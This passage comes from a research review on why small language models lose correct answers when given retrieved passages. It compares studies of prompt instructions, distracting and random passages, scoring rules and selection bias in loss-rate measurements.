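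With the off-topic passages, the model declined in all 147 runs, although it could answer most of the questions from memory. Unrelated text alone cannot easily explain a fall from 84% to zero. In the bar-examination study by Mahadi and colleagues, irrelevant legal text lowered small models' scores in English by at most 4.6 points. The instruction, which supplied the exact words for declining, is a much better explanation for the fall. An evaluator who counts "Not enough information" as a lost answer would record a 100% loss rate here, even though the model did what the prompt asked.

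These results come from one compressed model and only 37 distinct questions, some of them repeated. Fasolino also used a different instruction in the closed-book runs, which told the model to use its own knowledge. He did not run the off-topic passages with a permissive prompt, which would have separated the effect of the instruction from the effect of the text.

### Two prompts in one comparison

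The difference in instructions is a problem for loss rates in general. If the closed-book prompt lets the model answer freely and the RAG prompt restricts it to the passages, the comparison measures the combined effect of the passages and the restriction.

Canedo encountered this in a study of six large models and 125 questions. The prompts contained short facts from Wikidata, a public database, instead of passages. One such fact was that Sungkyunkwan University is in South Korea. Canedo scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompts contained no facts, the models scored 0.299 if they could answer to the best of their knowledge, and 0.035 if the prompt still told them to use only the provided facts.

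Canedo first compared models given correct facts and the strict instruction with models given neither. The facts appeared to lower F1 by 0.08 on questions whose database query used three relations and by 0.34 on those with four. When both groups had the strict instruction, the facts raised F1 by 0.27 on three-relation questions, and the result for four-relation questions was positive but inconclusive. Canedo retracted the original finding.

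The study also replaced each question's facts with those of another question. F1 was 0.005 under the strict prompt and 0.231 under a permissive one that invited the models to add their own knowledge. Canedo does not rely on this difference, though it appears to support the instruction view strongly, because the strict prompt also required a fixed answer format, which the scoring program parsed more reliably than free text. When the prompts contained correct facts, changing how the program handled free text alone reversed which prompt did better.

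That problem probably does not explain the gap with wrong facts, because Canedo's figures imply that stricter scoring lowers the permissive result by only about 0.005. The required format may still have affected the answers, and the effect of permission varied widely between models. With the wrong facts and the permissive prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.387, slightly more than with no facts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.027. None of the six models is small, so the study is useful here mainly as a warning about how to compute a loss rate.

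### Prompts with no instruction

If explicit instructions caused most of the losses, a prompt without them should do little harm. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, tested six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with such a prompt. Their 959 multiple-choice questions each include the option "Insufficient information". One question is who was prime minister of India on a day in February 2012, when Manmohan Singh held the office. A false statement names Atal Bihari Vajpayee as prime minister on that day, and a true one places him in office in 2002, so both point to the same wrong option.

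When the prompt included no instructions on how to use the statement, the false version led the models to the wrong option on 75% of the questions whose answers they knew (64% for Qwen3-8B and 78% for Llama-3.1-8B). True statements about a different time, place or entity did so on 29% (18% and 26%, respectively).

Large models behave similarly when a single sentence contradicts them. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a wrong statement directly before each of 450 questions, without any instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong answer from the statement in 98% to 99% of cases. (These were not only known questions.)

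A defender of the instruction view can reply that placing text before a question implies an instruction to use it. People read exam papers that way, and a model trained on human text may do the same. This is plausible, but it makes the view much harder to test, because any use of a passage could then count as obedience. We can still test whether an explicit instruction cancels the implied one. In Jeripity Venkata's five models, telling the model to use its own knowledge cut the share of answers taken from the statement from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. So even among large models, the instruction sometimes fails more often than it works.

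### An instruction to be faithful

Wang and colleagues then reran all 959 questions with a more careful instruction. The models were to use only evidence that applied to the exact question, without correcting it from outside knowledge, and to choose "Insufficient information" if that evidence was missing or contradictory. The table shows the average results on known questions when the only statement was true but about something else.

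| | No instruction | Faithfulness instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 56.8% | 7.0% |
| Wrong option the statement points to | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| "Insufficient information" | 12.2% | 77.9% |

With the new instruction, the statement misled the models about half as often, but the loss rate rose from 43% to 93%. An evaluation that reported only the first result would make the instruction look successful. Qwen3-8B chose "Insufficient information" on 87% of these questions and Llama-3.1-8B on 94%. Both models could answer the questions from their own knowledge, but the new instruction forbade them to use it. This is the clearest evidence that a small model can lose correct answers by following its instructions.

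In the same rerun, the models did not follow the instruction consistently. When a correct and a false statement appeared together, they were supposed to answer "Insufficient information". Qwen3-8B did so 92% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B only 11%. The instruction also lowered accuracy even when the prompt contained only the correct statement. Average accuracy on all 959 questions fell from 98.7% to 91.3%, with Qwen3-8B at 77.9%. Because the instruction combined several demands, the experiment does not show which of them caused which change.

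### Whether very small models can use permission

The main objection to the instruction view comes from Pandey's test of a 3B model, in which a permissive prompt recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. The objection is stronger for the 130 of 200 questions whose passages did not contain the answer, where the model had to rely on memory. Without passages, it got 13 of these right. With passages, it got 5 right under each of the three prompts, including the one that told it to fall back on its own knowledge.

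The test was too small to rule out an effect as large as the one Zhou and colleagues found. The 3B model answered 39 of the 200 questions correctly closed-book. If permission had preserved 12% of those answers, as it did for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the gain would have been about five questions. Pandey observed a gain of one, which could easily happen by chance if the true gain were five. But even a gain of five would be only a third of the model's net loss of 15 correct answers with the default prompt. The wording of the prompt was probably a minor cause, at least for this model.

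The 3B version may not be typical. When Pandey's models failed with oracle passages, it refused to answer much less often than the 1.5B and 7B versions. Pandey attributes this to differences in how the developers trained each version to follow instructions. A test of permission on the 1.5B or 7B version might have given a different result.

Permissive instructions may also be harder for a model to follow than restrictive ones. A model can follow "answer from the context" by copying something from the prompt or declining, but to follow "prefer your own knowledge if they conflict", it has to produce an answer that is not in the prompt while the passage makes another answer more likely. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) steered models towards copying from the prompt or recalling from memory and found copying easier to induce, which offers some support for this difference. A very small model might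 therefore obey a strict instruction but be unable to follow a permissive one. The strict instruction would then contribute to the loss of correct answers, but making it permissive would not help.

One could test this by giving the same prompts to several sizes of one model family, such as the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, and scoring them on questions that all of them know. Yigit-Sert gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B identical prompt templates but did not limit the comparison to questions both models knew. Doing so can change the result. In the audit by Zhou and colleagues, the Strict-minus-Soft gap for Llama-3-8B was 14.0 points on the questions it knew and 17.7 on the 232 that Qwen3-8B also knew.

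The experiment would need misleading passages, on-topic passages without the answer, and unrelated passages, each tested with a strict instruction, a permissive instruction and no instruction. It should count refusals separately from wrong answers. If very small models can follow the permissive instruction, it should reduce losses by a similar amount at every size. Otherwise, its benefit should shrink towards zero in the smaller models while the losses remain. Zhou and colleagues used about 200 known questions, which gave a margin of roughly 3 points either way on the gap. The 1.5B model answered only 9% of Pandey's questions correctly without retrieved text, so finding 200 known questions for it would take at least 2,200 similar ones.

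## The view that poor passages do the damage

Answering from the passages does no harm when they contain the right answer, so the lost answers may be due to poor search results. On this view, small models use good passages well and lose correct answers mainly when the search returns text that lacks the answer or suggests a competing one. Better passages should then prevent most of the losses, with no change to the model or the prompt.

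### One model, two sources of passages

Dong and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen3-8B the same questions with passages from two sources. One was a small pool of candidate passages for each question, which usually contained the answer. For TriviaQA, the pool held the dataset's own evidence documents, cut into chunks of up to 1,200 characters. The other source was a single index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The same neural retriever ranked the passages in both cases, and the prompt listed the top few and asked for a short answer.

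| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA, pool | TriviaQA, Wikipedia | Natural Questions, pool | Natural Questions, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, closed-book | 54.1% | 54.1% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Accuracy, one passage | 77.7% | 52.1% | 61.4% | 27.8% |
| Accuracy, five passages | 84.1% | 55.5% | 65.9% | 32.3% |
| Rescue rate, five passages | 33.7% | 14.7% | 44.3% | 16.9% |
| Harm rate, five passages | 3.7% | 13.2% | 2.1% | 8.4% |
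| Loss rate, five passages | 7% | 24% | 9% | 35% |

The closed-book answers are the same for both sources, so each pair of loss rates covers the same known questions. Of about 1,080 known TriviaQA questions, the model lost about 264 with Wikipedia passages and 74 with pool passages. Switching from Wikipedia to pool passages eliminated around three-quarters of the loss on both datasets.

This doesn't fit well with the idea that any added text does the damage. The pool prompts were probably no shorter than the Wikipedia ones, since Dong and colleagues estimate that the model took 276 milliseconds to answer TriviaQA questions with five pool passages, compared with 201 with Wikipedia passages. Adding one Wikipedia passage lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 2 points, but adding more raised it again. However, each extra passage may also contain the answer, which could hide some harm from the added text.

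Two other small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, did about as well in smaller tests with TriviaQA pools, where the published figures imply loss rates of 9% and 7%. Qwen3-8B's weakest pool result came from MS MARCO, a set of search queries supplied with passages. The harm rate there was 2.8%, but the model knew only 14.7% of the answers, so its loss rate was 19%. The MS MARCO labels are also less reliable, as a manual audit found errors in 12.5% of the labels sampled.

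*M4-RAG* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that answer questions about images. The models kept 95% to 100% of their correct answers when the retrieved material was highly relevant, but only 40% to 60% when it had the lowest relevance scores. These figures come from different questions, and a search may succeed more often on questions whose answers a model knows securely. Dong and colleagues avoid that problem by keeping the questions fixed.

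Neither result shows that small models can resist bad text, because a model that always copied the passages would also keep its known answers when the passages were right. The pool results show when models lose correct answers, but not whether a model follows a poor passage because of its instructions or for some other reason.

### Near-topic and random passages

A passage that lacks the answer may be related to the question or irrelevant to it. A search for the colour of Napoleon's horse might return a passage about the colour of his wife's horse, or one about something else entirely. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) compared these two kinds of passage on 10,000 queries from Natural Questions. Each prompt contained the *gold passage*, the Wikipedia passage that the dataset pairs with the question. They put other passages before it, either distracting ones,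 which the retriever had ranked highly but which lacked the answer, or ones drawn at random from Wikipedia. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-2-7B.

| Passages added to the gold passage | Distracting | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 52.2% |
| 14 | 41.2% | 58.6% |
| 18 | 37.8% | 55.9% |

Adding one distracting passage lowered accuracy by nearly 14 points, even though the right answer was still in the prompt. Random passages did less harm, and adding 14 of them made the model slightly more accurate than it was with the gold passage alone. When the researchers put 15 random passages before four ordinary search results, accuracy also rose, from 18.7% to 25.3%, a relative gain of 35%. Even strings of random words helped. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that a model's attention can become too concentrated, which degrades its output, and that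 random text may prevent this.

The benefit has not held up. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) first reproduced it with the original settings, which were unusually restrictive. The prompt had instructions to answer in at most five tokens and to reply "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer, but it omitted the models' chat format. The program also cut off every answer after 15 tokens.

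With these settings, Llama-3-8B scored 14.6% with the gold passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. The increase is misleading because 73.6% of the model's outputs with the gold passage alone were placeholders, such as a row of underscores, and the random text somehow made these less likely. For Mistral-7B, Falcon3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, random passages lowered accuracy even with the original settings.

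Mazuryk and colleagues then used the chat format, allowed 100 tokens, and removed the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" option. All five models they tested scored between 81% and 87% with the gold passage alone, and adding 14 random passages lowered their scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Random passages still helped in one case, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score from 76.1% to 78.4% with a different prompt.

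So random passages don't reliably help, but they do little harm. Fourteen of them come to about 1,400 words, nearly three times as much text as Pandey's models received. This counts against the displacement view, but less than it would if these models had needed to recall the answer instead of finding it in the prompt.

Mazuryk and colleagues used only the original settings when they repeated the experiment with distracting passages, so the same restrictions may have exaggerated the 14-point drop. Another study measured the harm with a less restrictive prompt.

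### How strongly a passage distracts a model

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replaced the division into distracting and random passages with a score from 0 to 1. They first exclude any passage that contains or implies the correct answer. They then give a model the question and one passage, and instruct it to answer only from the passage or, if the answer isn't there, to reply "NO-RESPONSE". The score is the probability that the model does not decline:

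distracting effect = 1 − P("NO-RESPONSE" given the question and the passage).

In practice, they read the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE" where the answer would begin, so the model doesn't need to generate anything. If that probability is 0.03, the passage has a distracting effect of 0.97.

One of their questions asks when a manufacturer first put an airbag in a car, and the reference answer is the 1970s. One passage describes the 1987 Porsche 944 Turbo as the first car with driver and passenger airbags as standard. It scored 1.0 for Qwen2.5-7B, and the model answered 1987 when the prompt contained both this passage and the gold passage. A passage about airbag patents from the early 1950s scored 0.0 for the same model, which then answered correctly. The patent passage scored 0.95 for the 3B version, which answered with the date of a patent application.

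A passage can score high without doing harm if the model already knows the answer, because ignoring the passage and answering correctly from memory also counts as failing to decline. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question, since a habit of answering from memory should raise all of those scores about equally. The score also means little for models that rarely decline, such as Falcon3-3B, which often answered regardless of what the passage contained.

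They then tested whether the score predicts actual errors on queries from Natural Questions. They added either a weak distracting passage (score below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8) to the gold passage, and averaged the results over both orders of the two passages.

| | Gold passage only | With a weak distracting passage | With a hard distracting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
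| Qwen2.5-3B | 80.9% | 75.5% | 69.4% |
| Falcon3-3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% |
| Falcon3-7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

A hard passage lowered scores by 7 to 12 points and a weak one by 0.5 to 5.4. The harm is probably greater when the answer is only in the model's parameters, as Amiraz and colleagues also suggest. In another of their tests, with five passages per question, Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.4% on TriviaQA when the passages included the answer and 39.8% when they didn't. The questions in the second group may have been harder, which would explain part of the gap, because searches are more likely to fail on hard questions.

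### Where hard distracting passages come from

Amiraz and colleagues looked for hard distracting passages by taking the highest-ranked search results that lacked the answer, with and without a *reranker*, a second model that reads the question and each passage together and reorders the results. They also altered the search by taking the list of numbers that represents the question in the retriever and subtracting the list for the correct answer. This ranked passages higher if they were close to the question but far from its answer.

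Some questions have no good distracting passage in the collection, so they also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write passages of four types:

- a passage on a closely related topic, such as the birth of Abraham Lincoln's son for a question about Lincoln's own birth;
- a passage about a hypothetical or different situation in which the answer would be different;
- a passage that mentions a wrong answer in order to deny it;
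- a passage that offers a wrong answer as a possibility, for example that builders *may* have used a certain method for the pyramids.

Of the four, the passages that offered a wrong answer as a possibility were the most distracting on average, and those on a related topic were the least. A passage on a related topic therefore seems to do most harm when it also contains something that could pass for an answer to the question, which a random passage almost never does. This fits Liu's finding that competing sentences harmed small models far more than neutral filler did.

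Ordinary search was very good at finding such passages. For about half the questions, the most distracting passage was the highest-ranked one without the answer after reranking. Higher-ranked passages were more distracting, and adding the reranker made the top five even more so. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) likewise found that more advanced search systems return more distracting passages. This is likely because the apparent relevance that leads a strong retriever to return a passage also misleads the model.

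This complicates the advice to improve the search. A better retriever finds the answer more often, which should prevent losses, but the passages it returns when it fails are more harmful. Choosing a different model wouldn't help much either, because the scores correlated strongly across the seven models tested.

### Why Pandey's oracle passages did so little

The main evidence against this view is Pandey's finding that oracle passages hurt nearly as much as ordinary ones. About four-fifths of the 7B model's loss remained with oracle passages, whereas only about a quarter of the loss remained with pool passages in the experiment by Dong and colleagues. The two experiments also gave different results for how well small models read. On Natural Questions, Pandey's 7B model correctly answered 12.5% of its unknown questions with an oracle passage, while Qwen3-8B answered about 58% of its unknown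 questions with pool passages.

The studies differ in at least five ways.

| | Pandey | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
| Parameters | 4 bits each | 16 bits each in the timing runs |
| Prompt | Answer based on the context | Passages listed, short answer requested |
| Good passages | One containing the answer's text, placed first | The top five from the question's own pool |
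| Correct answer | Matches the reference exactly | Matches or contains the reference |

Model generation explains little of the difference, because Qwen2.5-7B answers well from good passages in other experiments. Pandey's figures imply that it answered about 23% of all questions correctly with an oracle passage. On Natural Questions with the gold passage, it scored 82.4% in a test by Amiraz and colleagues and up to 87.1% in one by Mazuryk and colleagues. In *Agri-Query* (2025), which tested models on questions about an agricultural machinery manual, it reached 86% with good retrieval, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 88%.

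*Compression* is also unlikely to be the main cause. Mazuryk and colleagues compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of two older models. With the gold passage alone, Llama-2-7B scored 56.5% at 4-bit and 60.9% at 16-bit, while MPT-7B scored 18.1% and 17.5%. With random passages added, the compressed Llama-2 outscored the uncompressed version by up to 12 points. Nobody has made the same comparison for Qwen2.5-7B in these experiments, but the effect would have to be many times larger to account for the gap.

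Prompts could matter a great deal. Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.6% with the gold passage under the original settings of *The Power of Noise*, and 87.1% after Mazuryk and colleagues changed the instruction, the chat format and the output limit. Accuracy changed by at most 3.5 points when Pandey tested three prompt wordings, but that test used the 3B model and ordinary passages. Scoring also contributes, and the next section covers it.

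The most suspicious difference is in what counts as a good passage. Pandey sampled the small Wikipedia collection by article title, so it will usually omit the article that a question is about. Yet three-quarters of the questions had a passage containing the text of the answer. Some facts appear in many articles, but a lot of these matches must be accidental. For a question about Jutland, for example, a passage could contain the answer "Denmark" without giving any information about Jutland. Half of the questions came from HotpotQA, where a single passage often can't establish the answer even if it contains it.

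Pandey acknowledges that some of the matches may be incidental. Excluding the 15% of oracle passages with the lowest scores changed accuracy by no more than 1 point, but this is reassuring only if few of the passages were bad. If most were, the comparison with the oracle condition would have been between two sets of poor passages, and the similar loss rates would be expected on this view.

The position of the oracle passage may have made the results worse. Pandey placed it first, so if the question came last, the other passages separated the two. In the experiment by Cuconasu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B scored 38.0% when the gold passage came after four distracting passages, next to the question, and 27.5% when it came before them.

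A replication should therefore vary the passages first. It could keep Pandey's compressed Qwen2.5-7B, prompt and scoring, and replace each string-matched passage with the gold passage from Natural Questions. The loss rate should drop from about 42% towards the 9% that Dong and colleagues found with pools if poor passages cause most of the damage, and hardly change if any added text causes it. Fewer than 100 known questions would be enough to show a difference that large. If the loss rate stayed high, the prompt and chat format would be the next things to change, since they moved the same model's score by 27 points with the gold passage already present.

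## How much of the measured loss is real

Some of the lost answers that a study records may result from the scoring rule or chance rather than the retrieved passages. With ordinary search results, Pandey measured loss rates of 51% to 64% in models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, while Dong and colleagues measured 24% and 35% in a model of 8 billion. The way the researchers counted losses may explain part of each figure and part of the gap between the two studies.

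### Correct answers in the wrong form

Pandey's exact matching ignored only differences in capital letters, articles and punctuation. When asked for the capital of Australia, the 3B model wrote a sentence that named Canberra and gave the year it was chosen, and the program marked the answer wrong.

This rule particularly penalizes answers to known questions. A question is classed as known only if the model gives a bare, exact answer closed-book, so any later change of style counts as a loss. Passages can cause such a change. In *Models for minimalist RAG* (Subramanian, Gungor and Elango, 2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained to answer from passages referred to its source in 42% of its answers, with phrases such as "based on the passage". Even meaningless text can change an answer's length. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026), putting made-up words before the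 question made GPT-4.1's answers to factual questions 19% longer and GPT-5.4's answers to exam questions 9% shorter.

Looser scoring raised the accuracy of Pandey's 7B model on unknown questions with oracle passages from 14.6% to about 21%. Pandey doesn't report this effect for known questions. Wordy and partly matching answers made up 7% to 8% of all failures with oracle passages. If their share was the same on known questions, counting them as correct would lower the 7B model's loss rate from 41.6% to about 38%. The share could well be higher on known questions, since a model that knows an answer is more likely to include it somewhere in a long reply.

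Pandey also scored Llama-3.1-8B by word overlap (F1), which gives another indication of how much of the loss is real. With the dense retriever, the model's F1 fell from 34.5% to 25.3%, a relative drop of 27% that matches the drop in its exact-match accuracy. But F1 also marks down wordy answers, and the sentence about Canberra would score about 0.15 out of 1. Scoring probably explains a few points of Pandey's loss rates, but finding out how many would require rescoring the known questions.

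The looser rule that Dong and colleagues used avoids this problem but has the opposite one. It can count an answer that lists several candidates as correct because one of them is right.

### Format failures in 1B models

Both errors become large in very small models. Subramanian and colleagues gave models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters questions with supporting text, and many could not keep to the required output format. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe, Llama-3.2-1B repeated all three options in 321 of 500 cases. It appeared to score 80%, but it scored 16.8% in the final results, which required a single answer. On FEVER, where the model must decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, the same model's accuracy fell from 49% to 23% once answers containing both verdicts counted as wrong.

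Another model, Pythia-1.4B, got 44% on PubMedQA largely by repeating an instruction that contained the word "yes". Without those repetitions, it got 9%. Strict scoring can also understate a model's ability. Phi-1.5 tended to invent extra options before choosing one, and its accuracy rose from 16% to 25% when the scoring program read only the text after "Answer:". Several other models scored zero on whole datasets. OPT-1.3B, for example, copied the entire context for every FEVER claim under the first prompt.

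When a model copies a passage that contains the answer, the scoring rule determines whether the copy counts as a loss. A rule that looks for the reference answer anywhere in the output marks it correct, while exact matching marks it as a loss. Neither score is good evidence of whether the model still knows the answer. Pandey's 360M model, which lost all 11 of its known answers, may be a case of this kind, since Pandey describes its output as incoherent. Researchers should read the outputs of models with around 1 billion parameters before comparing their loss rates with those of 7B models.

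### Refusals

A refusal and a wrong answer both count as losses, but only the refusal signals that something went wrong. The user can see it, and the system can respond by running the model again without passages.

In Fasolino's test with off-topic passages, the model declined every time, so a second run without the passages would have recovered every lost answer. Under the faithfulness instruction that Wang and colleagues tested, refusals made up 77.9 of the 93.0 points of loss, so a second run could have cut the loss rate to about 15%. In Pandey's test of a 7B model with oracle passages, refusals were 24% of the failures. If the share was the same on questions the model could already answer, refusals account for about 10 of the 41.6 points of loss.

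A drawback of the second run is that it also brings back wrong closed-book answers to questions the model was right to decline. Still, a developer would treat a 40% loss rate made up of refusals quite differently from one made up of confident errors, and a single total doesn't distinguish them.

### Oracle passages that may not support the answer

Pandey's search results suggest that many of the oracle passages contained the answer's text only by chance. The dense retriever placed a matching passage in its top 20 for only 38% of the Natural Questions queries and 31% of the HotpotQA ones, or about 344 questions in all. For the other 412 questions with an oracle passage, that passage ranked below 20 passages that lacked the answer. A passage that really answers a question usually resembles it closely enough to rank higher, although in HotpotQA the second article in a chain of facts may share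 few words with the question. The collection also had limited coverage. Pandey prepared a third set of 500 questions on obscure subjects, and no search method found an answer to any of them.

As a rough calculation, suppose that the 7B model's loss rate falls to 9% when a passage truly supports the answer, as it did for Qwen3-8B with the candidate pools on Natural Questions, and stays at the 51% seen with ordinary passages when the match is accidental. The observed 42% would then mean that only about 23% of the oracle passages supported the answer. Nobody knows the true share, but reading a hundred of the passages would give a fair estimate. If most of them support the answer, Pandey's 42% is much stronger evidence that small models lose answers even with good text. The objection doesn't apply to the losses with ordinary passages, because those passages came from a real search.

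Zhou and colleagues had human annotators judge 1,000 of their edited passages. The annotators found that 94.6% supported the intended wrong answer and 88.1% met all four of the study's criteria. Removing the faulty edits widened the gap between the Strict and Soft instructions slightly, from 12.3 to 12.8 points.

### Known questions and luck

Some of the closed-book answers that put questions in the known group were lucky. Because the group starts at 100%, chance can only lower its score on a second attempt.

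Suppose a model always answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and has a 40% chance on each of the other 50. One closed-book run yields about 70 correct answers, 50 secure and 20 lucky, and these become the known questions. Now run the model again, still with no passages. The secure answers stay correct, but 12 of the 20 lucky ones come out wrong. The loss rate is 12 out of 70, or 17%, and nothing in the prompt has changed. In general, if *p* is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, then

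expected loss rate from chance alone = Σ *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ Σ *p*,

with the sums taken over all questions.

The second run also correctly answers 12 of the 30 questions the model first missed, so overall accuracy stays at 70%. Chance raises both the loss rate and the rescue rate but doesn't shift the net effect on average, so the net effect gives a minimum for the real loss. Pandey's 7B model answered 18.5% of the questions correctly without passages and lost 3.0 points of accuracy overall with ordinary passages. At least 16% of its correct answers (3.0 ÷ 18.5) were therefore lost for reasons other than chance, give or take the sampling error in the net effect. The same minimum is 14% for the 3B model and 18% for the 1.5B model. The real losses were probably larger, because the passages also supplied some answers the model had missed, which offset part of the loss. In the TriviaQA experiment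 by Dong and colleagues, accuracy rose slightly with Wikipedia passages, so the minimum is zero, and the totals alone can't show how much of the 24% loss rate is due to chance.

Many studies use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable token. Repeated runs then give the same answer, but this doesn't remove the problem. If a model gives "Portugal" a probability of 0.45 and "Spain" 0.44, it will answer "Portugal" every time the prompt is the same, but almost any change to the prompt could switch the answer. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues caused a fall of 1.1 in raw score by adding an unrelated sentence, which would overturn any answer with a smaller lead if the other scores didn't change. The known group includes questions where the correct answer only narrowly won, while those where it narrowly lost go into the unknown group, where a shift can only help.

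Picking cases by their scores can make a loss look much larger than it is. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) reanalysed tests in which coding agents attempted the same tasks with and without files of instructions called skills, usually up to three times each way. They picked cases in which an agent scored at least 80% without the files. Adding the files seemed to lower the score by 16.1 points in the runs used for picking, but lowered it by 0.5 points in runs they had held back, with a 95% interval from a fall of 4.0 to a rise of 3.1. Some loss remained in cases picked because the files had seemed to do harm, where the score fell by 56.2 points in the runs used for picking and by 9.9 in the held-back runs.

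The same bias can make a useless remedy look good. Zhang and Long tested a rule that leaves out the files whenever the agent already does well without them, much as a confidence gate leaves out retrieved passages. The rule appeared to gain 2.9 points. When they shuffled the labels "with" and "without", so that the files could have no effect, it appeared to gain 4.5 points. On held-out runs, it gained 0.1 points.

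The bias affects every retrieval loss rate measured against a single closed-book run, including Pandey's. It does not affect comparisons between two kinds of passage or two instructions on the same known questions, because both sides include the same lucky answers. Such comparisons include the Strict-minus-Soft gap and the difference between pool and Wikipedia passages.

The misleading rate is also fairly reliable, since an answer that changes by chance will rarely match the one wrong answer that the experimenter chose. In the two-model audit by Zhou and colleagues, the models gave that answer in at most 0.3% of cases with unedited passages. But their counts imply that the models failed to match the reference answer on 14% (Llama-3-8B) and 12% (Qwen3-8B) of trials with known questions, even though the unedited passages contained it. These failures could come from exact matching, lucky closed-book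 answers or the unrelated passages beside the good one. The audit can't separate these causes because it made only one closed-book request per question.

### Meaningless text and repeated runs

Zhang and colleagues avoided the selection problem by running every question many times. They placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words, such as "nwz grfogdm qzdk", before questions from four datasets. Eight models, none of them small, answered each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, using each of ten texts twice.

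The change for each question is the share of correct answers with the retrieved text minus the share without it. *Instability* is the average size of this change, ignoring its direction. *Worst-tail degradation* is the average drop among the 10% of questions with the largest drops.

Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of a model's chance of answering a question correctly. If that chance is 50% with or without the text, two sets of 20 runs will still differ by about 13 points on average. Such differences cancel in overall accuracy, but instability adds them up, and the worst-tail measure picks out the largest falls. To correct for this, the researchers built 1,000 imitation experiments from the closed-book runs alone, in which the text could have had no effect, and subtracted the average result from the observed one. The correction is large, reducing GPT-5.4's instability on SimpleQA, a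 set of short factual questions, from 5.8 points to 2.3.

The table gives corrected results on SimpleQA, the dataset closest to the questions in retrieval studies.

| | Accuracy without text | Net change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.0% | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8% | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.5% | −2.0 | 7.0 | 34.4 |
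| Mistral-Large-3 | 28.7% | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |

Mistral-Large-3's overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points when retrieved text was added. It fell by more than 50 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions, but gains on other questions offset most of that loss. Across all four datasets, instability reached 13.6 points and worst-tail degradation reached 53.2. When GPT-5.4 was asked which team came second in a 2018–19 Champions League group, it correctly answered Liverpool without the retrieved text but answered Napoli in a run with it.

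These changes persisted when the researchers used half of the runs to find the worst tenth and the other half to measure the fall, so they are not just noise. The fall on SimpleQA was 58.0 for Mistral-Large-3 and 14.1 for GPT-5.5. The length of the text mattered less than one might expect, since even ten tokens of made-up words caused some instability. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the instability but did not remove it. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, it fell from 3.1 to 1.7 points.

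The team also tested whether a model's closed-book uncertainty predicts these changes, measuring uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when the model gets a question right half the time. In GPT-5.4, more uncertain questions changed more. The correlation was 0.21 when the team measured uncertainty and change on separate runs; using the same runs for both had inflated it to 0.66 on one scale. But uncertainty barely predicted whether an answer would get better or worse. Answers therefore change in both directions, with the changes concentrated where the model was unsure, and a loss rate counts only the changes that start from a correct answer.

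In an appendix, the researchers applied the test to smaller models that they could run themselves. They used 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 tokens of made-up words, a little longer than Pandey's five passages. They read off the probability that each model gave to the correct option, so these results contain no sampling noise and needed no correction.

| | Accuracy without text | Net change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
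|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, base | 72.5% | −1.0 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, instruction-tuned | 73.8% | −4.5 | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B, base | 58.5% | −0.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B, instruction-tuned | 78.5% | −0.1 | 8.4 | 40.7 |

Instability is the sum of the average gains and losses, and the net change is their difference, so both averages can be calculated from these two figures. The tuned Qwen3.5-9B had an instability of 6.3 points and a net loss of 4.5, so it lost (6.3 + 4.5) ÷ 2 = 5.4 points and gained 0.9. A loss of 5.4 from 73.8 is about 7% of its correct answers. Lucky selection and wordy answers don't affect this figure, so it is the cleanest estimate available of how unrelated text affects a model of this size. It averages over several texts, so any single text may cause a larger loss. It is close to the net losses of 7% to 12% that Mahadi and colleagues found with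 irrelevant legal text in their four larger models, and far below the 51% that Pandey's 7B model lost with ordinary search results.

Tuning made both models less stable. In Olmo-3-7B, whose developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training, instability rose when the model learned to follow instructions and again when it learned from human-style preferences. Accuracy changed little in the first of those stages and improved in the second, so an accuracy score would not have revealed the added instability.

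### Controls for a sound study

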